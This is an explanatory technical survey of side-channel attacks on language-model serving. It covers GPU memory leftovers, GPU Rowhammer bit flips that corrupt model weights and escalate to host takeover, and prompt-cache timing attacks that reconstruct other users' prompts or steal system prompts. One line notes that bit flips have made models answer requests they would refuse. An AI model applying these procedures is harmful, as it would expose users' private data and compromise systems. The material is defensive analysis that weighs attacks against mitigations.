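Separate memory controllers keep an attacker from using memory delays to infer how busy a victim is, but some attacks on GPUs don't rely on measuring delays. On certain GPUs, an attacker could read data that the victim's program had left in memory. On others, an attacker can flip bits in stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, and can use this to bypass the isolation between programs.

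### Reading what another program left behind

A GPU has many compute units, each with a small, fast store called local memory. Programs use it for numbers they need repeatedly, such as pieces of the matrices a language model multiplies. The GPU should clear this memory before another program can use it, but in January 2024 Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* showed that many GPUs did not.

The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so a listening program could copy about 5.5 MB each run. This added up to about 181 MB per query over the roughly 33 layers of a seven-billion-parameter model. The listening program needed only ordinary permission to run programs on the GPU, and its GPU code could be under ten lines.

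Trail of Bits used the leftovers to follow another user's chat session. Fragments of the weights revealed which public model the victim was running, so the attacker could download a copy. The listener then waited for the model's output layer, which multiplies a vector h from the earlier layers by a weight matrix W to give every possible next token a score:

z = W h

W was about 128 MB, too large to capture, but the attacker already had it in the downloaded copy. The vector h was only about 4 KB and fitted in local memory, so the listener could copy all of it. The attacker then repeated the multiplication to find the token the victim's model had produced.

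Some tokens were missing or duplicated because the GPU ran the listener at the wrong moment. Others were wrong but close in meaning to the correct token, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name. Trail of Bits considered the recovered text more than enough to understand the reply, but gave no success rate.

The demonstration also relied on a modified copy of llama.cpp. Trail of Bits replaced one of its multiplication routines with a version that kept h in local memory, because the original stored partial results there instead. Trail of Bits says a more complex calculation would work with the original routine but didn't demonstrate it. The evidence that memory leaked between programs is therefore stronger than the evidence that an attacker could have read chats from an ordinary installation of llama.cpp.

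Data leaked between processes, users and Docker containers on shared Linux servers, and Windows and Mac computers were also affected. On phones, the listening app had to share the screen with the victim's app or swap places with it quickly. Code in web pages could read only zeros, because the browser's GPU interface clears the memory first. Trail of Bits thought cloud customers were unlikely to be exposed, because providers rarely let customers share a GPU without partitioning it.

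### Which makers were affected and what they fixed

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, but not on Intel's. Google also found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected.

The makers had four months between the first report and publication. The table shows how far they had got by January 2024.

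| Maker | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in the A17 and M3 processors; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| AMD | Devices still affected; AMD was considering possible fixes |
| Qualcomm | A firmware update protected some devices |
| Imagination | Fixed in a software release of December 2023 |

An older computer may still leak data if its owner never installed a later fix. The fix has to clear the memory as part of the victim's own GPU routine. One driver for AMD GPUs cleared it in a separate routine afterwards, so a listener could run before the memory was cleared.

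The document converter could have used this leak on a clinic laptop with an affected GPU, even from a different user account. This approach would not have worked on the clinic's rented server, which has NVIDIA GPUs.

### How repeated access changes a bit

A GPU's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. The charge gradually leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times per second.

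Repeatedly accessing one row makes the neighbouring rows leak charge faster. If an attacker does this enough times before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. The attacker needs permission to access only their own rows, because the electrical disturbance crosses the boundaries between programs.

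In July 2025, *GPUHammer* demonstrated for the first time that repeatedly accessing nearby memory rows can flip bits on an NVIDIA GPU. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, the weakest bit found flipped after about 12,300 accesses to a nearby row within a 23-millisecond refresh period. The memory chips also detect heavily used rows and give their neighbours an extra refresh. To get past this protection, the attacker has to access many decoy rows too, which leaves less time to access the rows near the target bit.

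The threat model requires an attacker who has user-level access to the GPU and can influence where the victim's data goes. The victim's data must be in the same memory bank as the attacker's, and error correction must be off.

Under time-slicing, a program's data stays in GPU memory while another program runs, so both tenants' data can share a bank. A time slice typically lasts 250 milliseconds, or about ten refresh periods.

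The attacker can't choose which bits are weak, so they have to influence where the victim's data goes. They find a weak bit in their own memory, then release that memory and wait for the victim's program to take it. The experiment used RAPIDS, a memory manager that immediately reuses whatever a program releases. NVIDIA's standard method takes longer to reuse memory, and the researchers left that case for future work.

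Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's (2025) attack flipped bits in every memory bank they tested on the A6000 GPU. They found only eight flips in total, and searching each bank took about 30 hours.

### What one flip did to a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, made up of a sign s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction m:

weight = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m / 1024)

For any weight smaller than 2, the exponent's highest bit is 0. If a flip changes that bit to 1, e increases by 16, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

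*GPUHammer* tested this on five image-recognition models. One flip reduced the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other four also fell, from between 57% and 77% to about 0.1% or less. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but on average eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

The effect of a flip depended on which bit it hit. Two of the four flips tested hit the exponent's highest bit. The other two hit the fraction, where they could change a weight by at most about 6%, and had almost no effect. None of the eight flips could hit the exponent's highest bit in models with 32-bit weights.

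The experiment didn't include a language model. The same fault in the clinic's assistant would probably produce nonsense. The doctor would notice, and the assistant would be out of service. A wrong dose in an otherwise normal letter would be more dangerous, but an attacker would need much finer control to cause one. Other researchers have used targeted bit flips to make language models answer requests they would normally refuse, so subtler changes are possible.

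### From a neighbour's model to the whole computer

A GPU's memory also holds its page tables, which translate each program's addresses into physical locations. An attacker who flips a bit in one of their own table entries can make that entry point to a different location. If that location contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit the table like ordinary data and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

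In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used this method to reach the computer's main memory from the GPU. Each table entry also records whether an address is in GPU memory or main memory. By changing that record, an ordinary user's GPU program could read and write all of main memory, including the operating system's data. The attack needed many more bit flips than *GPUHammer* had found, and Hu and colleagues produced an average of 129 per bank.

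GeForge, a different team's attack, instead corrupts the directory that points to the page tables, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Both attacks work only if the IOMMU, which checks a GPU's access to main memory, is off. It is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

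*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around the IOMMU's checks. The IOMMU still lets the GPU write to message buffers that belong to NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the operating system. The driver did not check the messages in these buffers, including the stated length of each one. By giving a false length, the attacker made the driver overwrite its own data, and used this to become the administrator of the whole machine. The final step exploits a software flaw, so NVIDIA could block it by making the driver check these messages, even if the memory bits can still flip.

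Access to the GPU's memory was damaging even without that step. Lin and colleagues stole a secret key from a cryptographic program in 44 of 1,000 runs and copied weights from a running language model server. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's math library, which reduced five image-recognition models to about 0.1% accuracy and altered their running time by less than 7%. Checking the weights for damage would not reveal this change.

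A bit flip can therefore threaten confidentiality as well as the model's answers. The team didn't try to recover a conversation. However, a language model's KV cache is in the same memory, and an attacker with a copy of the model could probably work out much of the text from the cache.

University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* says the whole attack takes less than 20 seconds on an A6000. That figure seems to leave out the search for a suitable bit flip. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) timed a similar attack from start to finish. It took about 22 hours with the hammering method from *GPUHammer* and 1.1 minutes with their own.

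### Which cards and memory types are vulnerable

Every successful test was on a card with GDDR6, a type of memory common in gaming and workstation GPUs.

| GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips in all five attacks |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | GDDR6 | Flips in GPUThor |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | 1,171 flips in GeForge |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | GDDR6 | No flips in GPUHammer or GPUBreach |
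| L4 (server) | GDDR6 | No flips in GPUBreach |
| A100 (data centre) | HBM2e | No flips in GPUHammer |

Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable, so the A6000 result does not come from a single faulty card. Hu's group also works independently of the Toronto group, which produced three of the five attacks.

The number of flips rose quickly as the methods improved. *GPUHammer* found the equivalent of 16 per gigabyte on an A6000, while Lin and colleagues found about 114,000 on the same type of card and 378,000 on an A5000. A card that shows no flips under one method may therefore show them under a better one. Lin and colleagues' method produced no flips on the other cards they tried, which had HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory.

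Large data-centre GPUs mostly use HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips. *GPUHammer* tested the A100 but not the newer H100 or B100, and the *GDDRHammer* survey didn't cover those generations either. Researchers have used laboratory equipment to flip bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 accesses, so HBM is not inherently immune. NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including those of the H100 and B100. If the clinic rents H100s, it can say that these five attacks have not been shown to work on them, but it can't conclude that the cards are safe.

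### What error correction changes

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the GPU check its data. On the A6000, one extra byte appears to protect every 16 bytes. The code allows only certain bit patterns, and any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. What the GPU does therefore depends on how many bits flip in the same block:

- **One flip:** the original is the closest valid pattern, so the GPU restores it.
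- **Two flips:** the GPU detects the error but can't tell which valid pattern is right.
- **Three flips:** the data may now be only one bit away from a different valid pattern. The GPU then changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction.

ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs on an A6000 by 3% to 10%, so owners often leave it off. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 instances. The four earlier attacks rely on ECC being off. NVIDIA recommended turning it on as the main defence, which was good advice while attackers could produce only scattered single flips.

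Lin and colleagues produced enough bit flips for two or three to fall in the same block by accessing the rows next to the target more often than the decoys. Earlier attacks accessed both about equally. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it "corrected" to the wrong value.

A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused one about every 1.02 hours, and a cloud server takes about 0.3 hours to recover, so the share of time the server is unavailable is

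0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

The A100 and later server GPUs can confine the damage to the program that triggered the error, so one tenant could no longer shut down the others this way.

ECC didn't prevent the attacker from taking over the host either. After a detected error, programs on the A6000 keep running for up to 10 milliseconds, which is long enough to use a corrupted page table to take control of the host if the IOMMU is off. The error that the GPU wrongly corrected didn't stop the program at all, so the attacker could continue with the *GPUBreach* method, which works with the IOMMU on.

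The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on four types of card with ECC on. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000, in a single-tenant setting. They rented the other three cards from a provider that didn't let them turn ECC on. The evidence for a takeover with both protections on is even weaker, since it depends on the single wrongly corrected error in four memory banks.

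ECC is still worth using because it makes the attack much slower. Finding suitable errors took four days with ECC on, versus less than a minute to find a usable flip with it off. An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. NVIDIA issued another security notice on 21 August 2026. The Next Web reports that the attack code will become public on 15 November, which will reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

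A threat model for a vulnerable card no longer has to assume that ECC is off. With ECC on, the attacker needs several days of access and usually a machine with the IOMMU off.

### NVIDIA's argument about simultaneous access

A Rowhammer attack between tenants requires both tenants' data to be in the GPU's memory at the same time. Their programs do not have to run at the same moment, because *GPUHammer* worked between programs that took turns. NVIDIA has argued that such an attack requires simultaneous access to the GPU, which is correct only if "access" means having data in memory.

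| How tenants share | Both tenants' data on the card at once? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Yes | GPUHammer and GPUBreach both worked in this arrangement |
| MPS | Yes | The GPUBreach team considers it exposed |
| MIG | Yes, in separate parts of the memory | One tenant can't corrupt another's data as in GPUHammer; nobody has established whether GPUBreach works |
| Virtual GPUs that take turns | Yes, in fixed shares | GPUBreach fails because a memory feature it needs is off; the papers don't test simpler corruption |
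| A whole GPU each | No | One tenant can't corrupt another's data on the GPU |
| One tenant after another | No | The next tenant loads fresh data, so earlier flips don't affect it |

NVIDIA's argument is therefore sound for the last two arrangements but misleading for time-slicing, which is the default. The argument also applies to NVIDIA's confidential mode, because that mode gives each GPU to a single virtual machine.

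The argument doesn't cover attacks on the host, which need no victim on the GPU. Suppose two customers have separate GPUs in one server but run in containers under the same operating system. A customer who takes over the operating system can still read the other's data, so giving each customer a whole GPU is not enough protection if the cards are vulnerable and the customers share a kernel.

Separate virtual machines are safer because the driver under attack runs inside the attacker's own virtual machine, so the takeover stops there, as a container escape would. The clinic's rented server has this protection and four GPUs to itself, so a neighbour can't use any of these attacks as published. A malicious program inside the clinic's own virtual machine could use them if the GPUs were vulnerable.

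The doctors' shared workstation is at greater risk if it has an A6000. Any program that can use the GPU could take over the computer and read every doctor's files and prompts, even if it runs under an account with no access to them. Turning on ECC and the IOMMU would make this much harder. NVIDIA could add protection by keeping page tables away from ordinary data, so that an attacker can't access the rows next to them.

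## Prompt caches shared between customers of one service

A co-tenant can also learn about another customer's prompts just by sending ordinary requests to the same model service. If the serving software reuses one customer's KV cache entries for another, an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

### Why a repeated beginning saves time

Prefix caching works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Reuse therefore stops at the first difference between two prompts, even if they match again later.

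For a prompt of N tokens, of which the first h are already in the cache, the wait for the first output token is roughly

wait ≈ time in the queue + c × (N − h)

where c is the average prefill time per token. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the effect on an NVIDIA A100 with a seven-billion-parameter model. With a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first output token took 149.6 milliseconds when the cache was empty and 32.8 when it held the shared text. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds, so a shorter match is harder to detect.

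Addagada saw the same effect on an Apple computer running Ollama, where 781 cached tokens cut the wait from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds. The document converter on the doctor's laptop could presumably use Ollama's open port to test guesses about the doctor's latest prompt.

### Testing a guess one token at a time

Suppose the clinic uses a hosted service with one cache for all customers, and the doctor's prompt begins "Patient has chronic kidney disease". Another customer has already worked out "Patient has" and wants the rest. If each word is one token, the attack might go like this:

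| Known so far | Guesses for the next token | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has | severe, acute, chronic | 3 |
| Patient has chronic | pain, kidney | 2 |
| Patient has chronic kidney | disease | 1 |

In each row, only the last guess matches one more token in the cache, so the server handles that request slightly faster. If the attacker's list of guesses has the correct token in position rᵢ at step i, recovering L tokens takes

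r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L

requests, or six in the example. An attacker who tried a 32,000-token vocabulary in random order would need about 48,000 requests for the same three tokens. Guessing all three at once could take 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10¹³. Attackers therefore use a language model of their own to rank the likely next tokens. Common phrases are cheap to recover this way, while a rare surname may take thousands of guesses.

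The attacker's own requests also enter the cache, so a wrong guess sent twice would look right the second time. To repeat a measurement, the attacker first has to push the earlier guess out of the cache, for instance by sending a lot of unrelated text.

### PromptPeek, Early Bird and InputSnatch

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies instead of their timing. It targets SGLang, a serving engine that could give priority to requests with the longest match in the cache. The attacker sends a group of dummy requests, then the guesses, then more dummies. Every dummy ends in the same unlikely token, which the first few put into the cache. The right guess and the later dummies each match one more cached token than the wrong guesses do, so the reply to the right guess arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the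 replies to the wrong guesses arrive last.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 2 13B, running on one A100, with simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. They report success rates of 99% for recovering a user's input when the attacker knew the surrounding template, 98% for recovering the template when the attacker knew the input, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. The 99% includes inputs recovered only in part. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to reveal a person's gender, age, weight and height.

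PromptPeek depends on SGLang's priority rule. Sun and Xiao (*Where the Savings Go*, 2026) checked the code and documentation of the mainstream serving engines and found that all of them, including SGLang, now take requests in order of arrival by default. A default installation would no longer produce the reordering that PromptPeek detects.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't need that rule, because it measures the wait for the first token. The researchers used it mainly to steal system prompts. They could tell whether a single extra token was in the cache with 99% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Each recovered token takes about 111 queries, so if every query were a separate guess, the attacker would get a false match for about one token in three. The attacker therefore needs to repeat promising guesses. The attack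 recovered system prompts with an average accuracy of 89%.

Song, Pang and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store finished replies and return them for any request with a similar meaning. An attacker therefore needs to guess only the topic of a request, not its exact words. The attacker could tell a hit from a miss 81.4% of the time with one attempt and 95.4% of the time with five.

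InputSnatch, from a third group in 2024, targets prompts with a fixed form and one or more blanks. According to Addagada, it recovered 62% of diseases but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions under realistic limits on time and requests. An attacker can list the possible diseases but not all the ways people describe symptoms. Against semantic caches, InputSnatch extracted between 43% and 100% of the content, depending on the prompts' area of law.

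The success rates of these three attacks aren't comparable, because reconstructing free text is much harder than filling in a blank. The difference matters most on vLLM, which by default reuses the cache only in whole blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker who knows nothing about a block has to guess all 16 tokens together, which gives about 10⁸³ possibilities with a vocabulary of 152,000. If the attacker knows the form and the block's only blank holds one of 60 illnesses, 60 requests are enough. Checking whether someone recently submitted the form with one particular illness takes one request. Large blocks therefore protect the doctor's free-text notes far better than they protect a standard form.

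### What the attacks take for granted

All three attacks require the service to share its cache among all its customers. The attacker's request must also reach the server that holds the victim's entry. If the service routes requests at random among ten servers, an attacker who sends each guess ten times has a 65% chance of reaching that server at least once. But many services deliberately send similar prompts to the same server. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says that OpenAI can route a request to a server that has already processed a prompt with the same beginning, which cuts the wait by up to 80%. In a service with a shared cache, such routing would also send the attacker's guess to the right server.

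The entry also has to stay in the cache until the attacker has finished. At Early Bird's rate, a referral letter of 300 tokens would take about 33,000 queries, or nearly an hour at ten per second. A busy server may delete the entry sooner to make room. Wu and colleagues' attacker checks for this by testing whether an earlier guess is still cached. The server deletes the least recently used entries first, so if that guess has gone, the victim's older prompt has probably gone too.

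Finally, the attack works only if the provider allows enough requests. A limit per account makes it slow to reconstruct a full prompt, although an attacker can open several accounts. Such a limit does little to stop an attacker who only wants to confirm one value.

### What providers do now

A shared cache was a realistic assumption in 2024. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites an audit from the second half of 2024 that detected prompt caching at eight of 17 commercial providers. Seven of those eight shared the cache across users.

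Published policies are now stricter. OpenAI says it doesn't share caches between organizations or processing regions, and its announcement of prompt caching had already ruled out sharing between organizations. Sun and Xiao cite similar limits in the documentation of Anthropic and of Fireworks, a model-hosting company that gives timing attacks as the reason. These are the companies' own descriptions. Sun and Xiao didn't test any live service, and the 2024 audit is too old to confirm current practice.

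If a provider follows such a policy, a stranger with a separate account can't probe the clinic's prompts. But an application's developer often sends every user's requests through one account. If the company behind the notes application does this, all its clinics share a cache. Song, Pang and colleagues showed that they could infer which documents another user had processed in a document-summary service built on a commercial model. Resellers can cause the same problem by merging their customers' identities. Sun and Xiao report that they and another team have observed this in live services.

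OpenAI lets developers separate their users with an optional key for each one, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing". An attacker inside the same organization with direct access to the API wouldn't need to measure response times, because each reply includes a count of the input tokens taken from the cache. However, OpenAI's recent models reuse the beginning of a prompt only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long, and only up to set points such as the end of a message. The attacker would have to guess everything up to one of those points, and so couldn't guess a message token by token.

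An operator who runs vLLM can separate users with a cache salt, a value that the server mixes into the labels of cache entries. vLLM labels each block with a hash (a short code calculated from the data), and each label also depends on the one before it:

h₀ = H(salt, block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

If two customers have different salts, their first labels differ and so do all the later ones. The same text then never matches across customers, so an attacker has no timing difference to measure. Trusted software has to assign the salts, because an attacker who could choose the victim's salt could share the victim's cache again.

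The clinic's rented vLLM server has a cache that only the clinic's own users can reach, so other tenants on the same physical machine can't carry out these attacks. A curious colleague could, unless the clinic gives each doctor a different cache salt.

### What separation costs

Giving each user a separate cache makes the server repeat work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% with the 70B version.

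Separating caches by user loses more reuse when different users' prompts have more in common. In three collections of prompts, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%, while reuse within one user's prompts ranged from zero to 31%. A service whose customers all start from the same long instructions would lose much more than one where people mostly continue their own conversations. Separating caches by organization loses less than separating them by user, because colleagues can still share.

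### Sharing only text that seems harmless

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV keeps every new cache entry private until software judges it safe to share. It uses simple rules to detect data such as e-mail addresses and identity numbers, a small language model to check the rest, and a larger model for doubtful cases. If a shared entry later attracts a suspicious burst of requests, SafeKV makes it private again. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of full separation. *CachePrune* (2026), whose lead author also led the work on PromptPeek, likewise argues that full separation gives up too much of the benefit.

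The guarantee depends on how SafeKV classifies text, and text that doesn't look private can still reveal something about the user. Sun and Xiao demonstrated this with an assistant that retrieves Wikipedia passages before answering questions. The passages are public, but the choice of passage depends on the user's question. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to pick the retrieved passage from four candidates. The attacker was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% of the time when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing. A doctor's question about a rare disease could leak in the same way even if SafeKV classified the retrieved passage correctly.

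Addagada's system, KVGov, gives each customer a salt derived from a secret on the server. Addagada also proposes starting the salt partway through the prompt, where the shared template ends and the customer's own text begins, but vLLM accepts a salt only for the whole prompt. For a template of 2,000 tokens followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates from other measurements that this change would give a wait of 41.2 milliseconds and keep 93% of the savings.

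Late salting relies on the idea that a template everyone uses can't distinguish one customer from another. That idea holds for general instructions but fails if the template is itself secret or if only some customers use it. For example, an attacker who finds a template for HIV referrals in the cache learns that someone recently wrote such a referral.

KVGov's experiments add little support for salts. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, and acknowledges that the attack's success rate falls from 100% to zero because of how the simulation works. The simulated PromptPeek also compares waiting times, whereas the published attack uses the order of replies. The case for salts rests on the hashing argument, which is sound without the simulation.

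*CacheSolidarity* (2026) records who created each cache entry and allows one reuse by another customer before restricting the entry. Sun and Xiao could detect both that first reuse and the resulting restriction.

### Delaying replies to a suspected attacker

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), which is unrelated to the MIRAGE processor cache, keeps one cache for everyone and looks for an attacker's behaviour instead of judging the text. Someone reconstructing a prompt has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users rarely do. Mirage counts these continuations and, once a sensitive beginning has too many, delays replies so that a cache hit looks like a miss. It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the next few in a burst that reveals the hit.

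The GPU still skips the repeated work and can serve other requests while the finished reply waits. Yan and Zhang report that all three published attacks did little better than guessing on SGLang, and that throughput was up to 1.6 times that of separated caches.

Mirage works best for secrets with many possible values. An attacker who only wants to know whether a form contains "positive" or "negative" needs just one or two requests, which arrive before the delays begin. Yan and Zhang don't claim that Mirage hides what the first few requests reveal.

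### Where the saved time goes

Sun and Xiao identify a more basic problem with delaying replies. When a request hits the cache, the server finishes it sooner and starts the next request in the queue sooner. An attacker can therefore detect the hit from the timing of a different request, even if the provider perfectly disguises the one that hit.

The server works in steps and processes up to a fixed number of tokens in each. Suppose the limit is 2,048. While the server is busy with an earlier request, the attacker sends two more:

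1. A probe with 1,024 tokens of guessed text and 48 new ones.
2. A "listener" with 2,000 new tokens, none of them from the victim's text.

If the guess is in the cache, the server processes only 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens, so both requests fit into one step. If it isn't, the server processes 3,072 tokens and the listener finishes a step later. On an idle vLLM server, the listener's first token arrived after about 153 milliseconds in the first case and more than 300 in the second.

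Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage:

advantage = P(answers "cached" | cached) − P(answers "cached" | not cached)

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. On an idle server, a single test scored at least 0.985. When other customers' traffic used up to half of the server's capacity, the attacker needed more listeners but still scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or longer. Heavier traffic weakens the signal.

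Random delays would have to be very long to hide this. In KVGov's simulation, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds left the advantage above 0.98 under load. To reduce it to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the test. Few users would accept the longer delays, which would also cancel the benefit of caching.

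Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but their argument seems to apply to it. By design, Mirage lets the GPU move on to other requests, so the saved time would affect what the attacker's listeners measure. Yan and Zhang tested whether an attacker could detect a cache hit from the delayed reply itself, which doesn't cover this case. Mirage may still prevent an attacker from reconstructing an unknown prompt, because Sun and Xiao show only how to confirm a complete text that the attacker already has.

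Confirming that a text is cached works better for an attacker with good reason to suspect a particular document, such as a copy of a medical report, than for one who tries thousands of texts at random. Up to half of capacity, the attacker wrongly answered "cached" less than 0.61% of the time. If one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time, but if only one in 1,000 is, the minimum falls to 14%.

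### Whether any sharing can be safe

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to every defence. If customers' views of the service reveal nothing about each other's text, no customer can get faster replies because of what others wrote, since the faster reply would itself be a clue. When some leakage is allowed, the average benefit to one customer from a text that k other accounts use is at most

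R × k × ε

Here, ε is the largest advantage an attacker can have, and R is the range of the benefit, such as the difference between the shortest and longest possible wait.

With ε = 0, the limit is zero, which settles the dispute for anyone who wants no leakage. A provider could still skip the repeated work and delay every reply until it would have been ready without sharing, but only the provider would gain, mainly by using less energy. It would also have to add safety margins to its timing, which would reduce the server's capacity.

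For small leaks, the proof rules out less than the paper's emphasis suggests. If 1,000 accounts use the same template and ε is 0.001, k × ε is 1 and the formula rules out nothing. This makes sense because finding such a template in the cache reveals almost nothing about any one customer. But the formula is only an upper limit and doesn't show how to build a system that achieves the benefit safely. An attacker who opens many accounts can fool a provider that shares a text only after many accounts have sent it.

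Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust each other. They recommend making any wider sharing an explicit option, with the provider stating the risk. The clinic could reasonably accept that option for its general instructions if they contain nothing secret. It would have to keep the consultation notes in its own cache, but vLLM's salt doesn't yet allow part of a prompt to be shared and the rest kept separate.

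## The operating assumptions, and what happens when they fail

Prompt-cache attacks become harder when other customers keep the server busy. Many hardware attacks also depend on what else the machine is doing, and on whether the victim's software stays the same between the attacker's preparation and the attack. Papers usually describe the shared hardware in detail but cover these operating assumptions in a sentence or not at all.

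### What the papers take for granted

Ding and colleagues assume that the system runs "under nominal operating conditions with a typical workload", but they don't say how many users or programs that means. In practice, the model server has to run at its usual pace, and other programs can't disturb the shared hardware much more than they did in the tests. The attacker interprets each measurement by comparing it with earlier ones, so activity from an unrelated program can look like the victim's.

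The attack by Weiss and colleagues requires a long-lived process, meaning one that keeps running from the attacker's preparation until the end of the attack. A restart can move the token table in memory, which makes the attacker's profile useless.

Ollama doesn't always meet this condition. By default, it unloads a model after five minutes without requests, and the process that holds the model's token table ends too. But any request can include an instruction to keep the model loaded, so the document converter on the doctor's laptop could send one to meet the condition.

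The model and its configuration also have to stay the same. The attack by Weiss and colleagues, which they describe as independent of the victim's model, is independent only until profiling begins. If the owner then switches models, the server builds a new token table and the attacker has to start again. SparLeak also works only if both stay the same, because the system prompt's KV entries must not move.

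The assumption of a known library is easier to satisfy. In the attack by Weiss and colleagues, the attacker must know which library converts tokens to text and where in its file the conversion function is. An attacker who doesn't know can monitor several likely libraries while sending prompts and see which one becomes active. An update may move the function, but the attacker can analyse the new file on the same machine.

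Precise timers matter most for attacks on the processor's cache. On a desktop running llama.cpp, Weiss and colleagues got the best signal by waiting 8 microseconds after detecting a conversion and then measuring for 15. In that time, they had to detect differences of only a few clock cycles. An ordinary program can do this with the processor's cycle counter. Prompt-cache attacks need less precision because they usually look for differences of many milliseconds, which an attacker can measure over a network.

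A desktop program can normally choose its core, which lets an attacker share the victim's innermost caches. But an administrator can restrict a container to certain cores, and a cloud customer can choose only among the virtual cores of their own machine.

Finally, some attacks need a profiling phase, because the attacker can't link a slow read in a cache set to a word without first seeing which words cause it. Gao and colleagues avoid this step by taking the positions from the model file.

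### Comparing the attacks

Weiss and colleagues include a table comparing their attack with those in three earlier papers. It lists where the weights must be, which model architecture each attack needs, whether it needs SMT, and what the attacker and victim share. The table labels the shared resources in the earlier attacks "special" and those in their own "standard", which is fair for library code. But they are comparing their own attack with earlier ones, and the table has no column for profiling, a long-lived process or the choice of a core, all of which their attack needs.

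The table also simplifies Ding and colleagues' work. It lists SMT and shared expert pages together as requirements of the CPU attack, but each belongs to a different side channel. For GPUs, it lists only the performance-counter channel and omits the TLB channel.

The table below adds the missing assumptions, along with the later GPU attacks and the prompt-cache attacks.

| Attack | What attacker and victim share | What the victim must run | Must the same process keep running? | Precise timer? | Profiling |
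|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues; Adiletta and Sunar | Memory pages of the model file | A model whose embedding lookup leaves traces in the CPU's caches | No | Yes | None on the victim's server |
| Ding and colleagues, CPU | A core, or the pages that hold the experts | A mixture-of-experts model | No | Yes | On a copy of the model |
| Ding and colleagues, GPU | Performance counters, or a GPU and the experts' weights | A mixture-of-experts model | No | Not for the counters | On a copy of the model |
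| Weiss and colleagues | Library code and a core with SMT | Any language model | Yes | Yes | On the victim's running server |
| Chen and colleagues (SparLeak) | An unpartitioned GPU | Sparse attention with a fixed, public system prompt | Yes | Only for replies | On a copy of the model, then on the victim's GPU |
| Gu and colleagues | A GPU divided by MIG | A model on an H100 or H200, handling one request at a time | No | Yes | On known models |
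| Song and colleagues | A memory controller | A model that keeps writing to main memory | No | Yes | On an earlier run with known reply lengths |
| PromptPeek, Early Bird and InputSnatch | A prompt cache | Any language model | Until the attacker has finished testing the cached text | No | A few requests to learn how hits and misses differ |

No attack has the fewest requirements in every column. The prompt-cache attacks need no shared processor or precise timer, while the attack by Gao and colleagues needs no preparation on the victim's server.

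### What profiling costs

In Weiss and colleagues' six-minute profile, the attacker uses each of the 250 requests to make the model repeat a sequence of ten chosen tokens five times. If the sequences share no tokens, they cover 2,500 tokens, or about 8% of Phi-3-mini's vocabulary. With this profile, the attacker's success rate on the first 32 tokens of a reply is above 55%, compared with 57.51% with unlimited profiling.

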